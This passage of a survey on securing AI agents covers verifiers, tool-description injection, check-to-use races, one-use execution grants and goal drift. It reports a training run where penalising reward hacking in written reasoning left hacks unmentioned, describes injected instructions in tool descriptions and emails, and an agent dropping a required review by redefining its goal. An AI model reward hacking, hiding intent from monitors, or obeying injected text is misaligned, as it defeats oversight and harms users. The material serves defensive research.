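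The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper lists GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model in one place and the stronger o1 in another. If only the protected agent used o1, some of the gain came from the model. RefineAct also seems to have supplied the user's approval in these tests by inserting a confirmation into the record for 231 actions. Real users might have refused some of them, or approved them without reading. The checks added 20.1 seconds to tasks that otherwise took 33.7 seconds.

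### Models that check their own actions

Once the rules exist, the simplest way to apply them is to ask the agent's model whether its next action is allowed. Nguyen's *VerAct*, a paper listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares this with a symbolic checker, a program that computes the answer from explicit rules. In tests covering 28,080 episodes with four language models, having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of this reduction to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic mistakes.

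In VerAct, the model proposes actions and the symbolic checker determines whether they are safe. This combination succeeded in 80.1% of episodes and never broke a constraint, while guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded in 15.4%.

The constraints suited a symbolic checker because they were rules such as medication limits, spending thresholds and steps that must come first. Such a checker can add up doses exactly, but fixed rules do much worse than model judges when a decision depends on meaning, as the AgentTrust tests showed. The absence of violations is less informative than the success rate, because a correct checker that receives every action will prevent every violation of its rules.

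A symbolic checker can also help a model improve its plan. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), accepted at ICLR, tested such a system on hazardous household tasks. The system took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of the goal conditions, more than any system it was compared with. It needed only 1.1 rounds of correction on average, so the planning model could usually correct its plan after one round of precise feedback.

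### Whether a plan in words binds the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often read it as a statement of what the model will do. A training accident at Google shows why this is risky. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

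Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

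The problem had grown by about a quarter, but anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a model for release, so the effect might be larger or smaller in other models.

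Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such accident. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up.

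When an interpreter executes a plan, the text of the plan causes the agent's actions. If training discouraged CaMeL's planning model from writing a line that emails a stranger, the agent would not send that email. The plan therefore cannot be wrong about which tools the agent will call, although fixing it in advance makes the agent much less useful on open-ended tasks.

Code does not reveal why the model chose a step. A line that saves a summary in a shared folder may look like routine filing, even if the model chose that folder because an outsider can read it. Checking who can read the folder would catch this without access to the model's reasons.

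### Tools that do not match their descriptions

An interpreter can follow a plan exactly and still cause an effect that nobody approved, because the plan contains only the names of tools. The checker relies on somebody's description of what each tool does. That description may be incomplete from the start, as with `read_file` and its stray copy, or become wrong later if the operator of an outside server replaces a tool's code but keeps its name and description.

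A description can also be an attack, since the harness puts it in the model's prompt. In an example from Liu (2026), *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a user is allowed to read a calendar note, and an outside description contains an instruction to forward a secret to an attacker. The call should fail even if someone clicks "yes" in the confirmation window, because permission to read a note does not cover sending anything to the attacker's address. Under two of Liu's rules, descriptions never grant authority, and an approval counts only if a matching permission already exists.

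Liu built these two rules and six others into two systems, a central runtime and a gateway. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 ordinary workflows. In 24 live AgentDojo tasks with a DeepSeek model, without the checks, attackers reached four of their goals, while both systems blocked every call that served an attacker. The permissions came from reference solutions to the tasks, and Liu notes that permissions this strict can also block legitimate variations.

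These results are guaranteed only if each adapter, the code that connects a tool to the system, accurately declares what the tool does and which resource it will use. The harness could store a copy of each tool's description and refuse to run the tool if the description changes, but this would not detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stayed the same.

A sandbox or kernel monitor can still catch an undeclared file write on the user's machine. If the tool runs on another company's server, neither a static check nor a monitor on the user's side can reveal what the tool does with a request, so the user can only limit what the agent sends.

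### Assumptions about the world

Plans also depend on facts that no tool description contains. The contract plan assumes that the message mentions only one Bob and that the company directory is up to date. RVPlan, a 2022 framework for automated planners, was an early answer to this problem. It monitors a plan's assumptions while the plan runs. For the contract plan, such a monitor could count the Bobs in the directory just before the email goes out and stop the plan if there were two.

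This turns part of the static check into a runtime check. The proof shows that the plan is safe if certain assumptions hold, and the monitor tests whether they do. It can test an assumption only if somebody has written it down and the monitor has some way to observe whether it holds. For example, the assumption that the message really came from a colleague may be neither written down nor observable.

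After an approved step, RefineAct records the step's postcondition as a fact and uses it to justify later steps, without checking it against the outside world. If the bank's tool returned yesterday's balance, RefineAct would still treat the precondition for the transfer as met.

### A folder that gains a reader

Even a correct description of the world can go out of date between the check and the action. Programmers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker makes the file's name point to a different file before the program opens it by name. The interval is usually a fraction of a second, but an agent may spend minutes on model calls or wait hours for someone's approval before it acts.

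Suppose a user asks an agent to save the contract summary in a shared folder. Only Ann and Carol may read the contract:

| Time | Event | People who can read the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent writes a plan to summarise the contract and save the summary in the folder. | Ann, Carol |
| 10:01 | A static check compares the folder's readers with the contract's and approves the plan. | Ann, Carol |
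| 10:02 | A model starts to write the summary. | Ann, Carol |
| 10:03 | A colleague shares the folder with Bob, for an unrelated reason. | Ann, Carol, Bob |
| 10:04 | The agent saves the summary. | Ann, Carol, Bob |

Nobody made an obvious mistake. The check was correct at 10:01, the colleague may have been allowed to share the folder, and the agent followed an approved plan. A monitor that looked up the readers again at 10:04 would have stopped the agent from saving the summary.

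That monitor still leaves a short gap between checking the list of readers and allowing the write to start. If the colleague shares the folder with Bob a few milliseconds after the check, Bob gets the summary anyway. An attacker who can trigger both the sharing and the write could keep trying until the timing works.

The check and the write therefore have to happen as one step, with no other change between them. For example, the file server could give the list of readers a version number that goes up with every change. The monitor would send this number with the write, and the server would accept the write only if the number was still current. A harness cannot provide this alone because it does not control the list, so the system that holds both the list and the file has to take part.

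No check on the agent would help if the colleague shared the folder at 10:05, after the write. The server would need a rule about sharing folders that contain confidential files, and it would have to cover people as well as agents.

### Permission to use once

Approvals go out of date in the same way as lists of readers. A user may approve a payment, after which the agent changes the amount, the company changes its policy, or the evidence for the payment expires. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe rules for such cases. The first version covers bank transfers and works roughly as follows:

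1. The agent submits the final action with every value filled in, including the amount and the recipient. An earlier plan or a description in words is not enough.
2. A checker compares the action with a trusted record of the user's intent and with two policies. The everyday policy can add requirements to the basic one but cannot weaken it.
3. The checker examines the required evidence. Missing, expired, contradictory or unknown evidence cannot support an approval.
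4. If everything passes, the system can issue an execution grant, a permission for that one action.
5. When someone tries to use the grant, the system validates it again under current conditions and marks it as used.

Santos-Grueiro's gate ties each permission to one exact action, and a used, expired or withdrawn permission can never become valid again. Wu and colleagues specify in more detail which changes between approval and use should invalidate a permission.

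The tests focused on timing. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once. Exactly one request succeeded each time, and the protected test action ran once. In another 100 trials, an attempt to withdraw the grant raced against an attempt to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. The software also gave the specified result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 checks on how grants change over time.

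This is good evidence that the rules can work in software, but the prototype kept its grants in memory and made no real payments. A bank's payment system would have to record the use of the grant and make the payment in one indivisible step, even if the two happen on different machines. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, list this among their assumptions, along with complete mediation and the correctness of the recorded intent.

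### Subgoals that the agent sets itself

On a long task, the agent's goals may change after the user approves the plan. An agent that meets an obstacle may divide the task, hand part of it to another agent, or replace a failed goal with an easier one. Every tool call may stay within the agent's permissions while the work drifts from what the user approved.

Zhu and Wang treat each change of goal as an event that needs authorisation. The user first approves a contract in structured form. It lists required and forbidden outcomes, available resources, outstanding duties and permitted sequences of actions. The agent must describe any new subgoal in the same form and supply evidence that it does not widen the contract. If *L*(*g*) is the set of action sequences still open under the current goal *g*, a replacement *g*′ must satisfy

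*L*(*g*′) ⊆ *L*(*g*).

Progent applies a similar test to single tool calls when its policy changes. Here the test covers whole sequences, and the replacement must also keep the earlier goal's duties and resource limits.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a software release failed. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software and may direct customers' traffic to the selected version, but someone must review the version between those two steps. The agent selects an unreviewed version, then changes its goal to "production responds" and drops the review. A list of permitted tools would allow the next call, which would send customers to the unreviewed version. Zhu and Wang's checker rejects the new goal before the agent can make that call.

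An automaton that remembers earlier actions would also stop this agent, though only at the last call. The one Zhu and Wang used for comparison blocked every forbidden sequence in their model but allowed all the operations in 11 cases where the violation did not show up in the sequence. Those cases involved the wrong resources, outdated information or the combined results of parallel subgoals. For example, an agent recovering from an error might use a permitted tool on every customer's account when the task concerned only one.

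The full system allowed no forbidden outcomes in 48 cases where the goal had drifted, and it completed all 48 harmless counterparts. It rechecks each protected action in an indivisible step and suspends the work if a relevant policy or fact has changed since approval.

The perfect score partly reflects the choice of cases. All of them fit a finite vocabulary of actions and outcomes, so the checker had every fact it needed. Many requests, such as "tidy up the customer records", would be hard to express in such a vocabulary. When the checker cannot decide, it returns "indeterminate" and the change does not take effect. The tests do not show how often this would happen with real agents.

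### Rights left over from finished work

An agent may also keep a permission it no longer needs. Suppose it gets permission to write to a shared folder, saves a summary there, and then starts reading the user's email. A malicious instruction planted in one of the emails could make it overwrite the summary. The permission was correctly granted for a task that is now finished, so a monitor that checks only current permissions will allow the write.

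TACIT's capabilities expire at the end of a block of code, which works if the task fits in one block. For longer tasks, Liu describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws rights once a trusted condition shows that the work is complete. If the agent later tries to use those rights, PORTICO refuses the attempt before it has an effect.

Liu tested withdrawal as part of 132 conditions with third-party tool servers. One configuration gave the agent handles, which are references that let it pass stored data to another tool without reading the data. This configuration blocked every write after a withdrawal and every leak through a handle, while allowing unrelated work to continue. A simpler method, which restricted the whole session, stopped leaks of readable text only by also refusing unrelated work.

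In two rounds of tests, the checks in Liu's runtime added only 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds to the median time for copying a file. The runtime rechecks current permissions when a delayed approval arrives, so a user who has since withdrawn a right does not have to cancel the pending request.

Something still has to decide when each right is no longer needed. If the agent's model decides, a planted instruction could lead it to keep a right too long. A fixed time limit avoids this but may interrupt a slow task. A plan written as code is better because a static check can find the last line that uses each right. In the contract plan, only the first line reads a file, so the harness can withdraw the right to read files as soon as that line has run, before any model reads the message that contains Bob's address.
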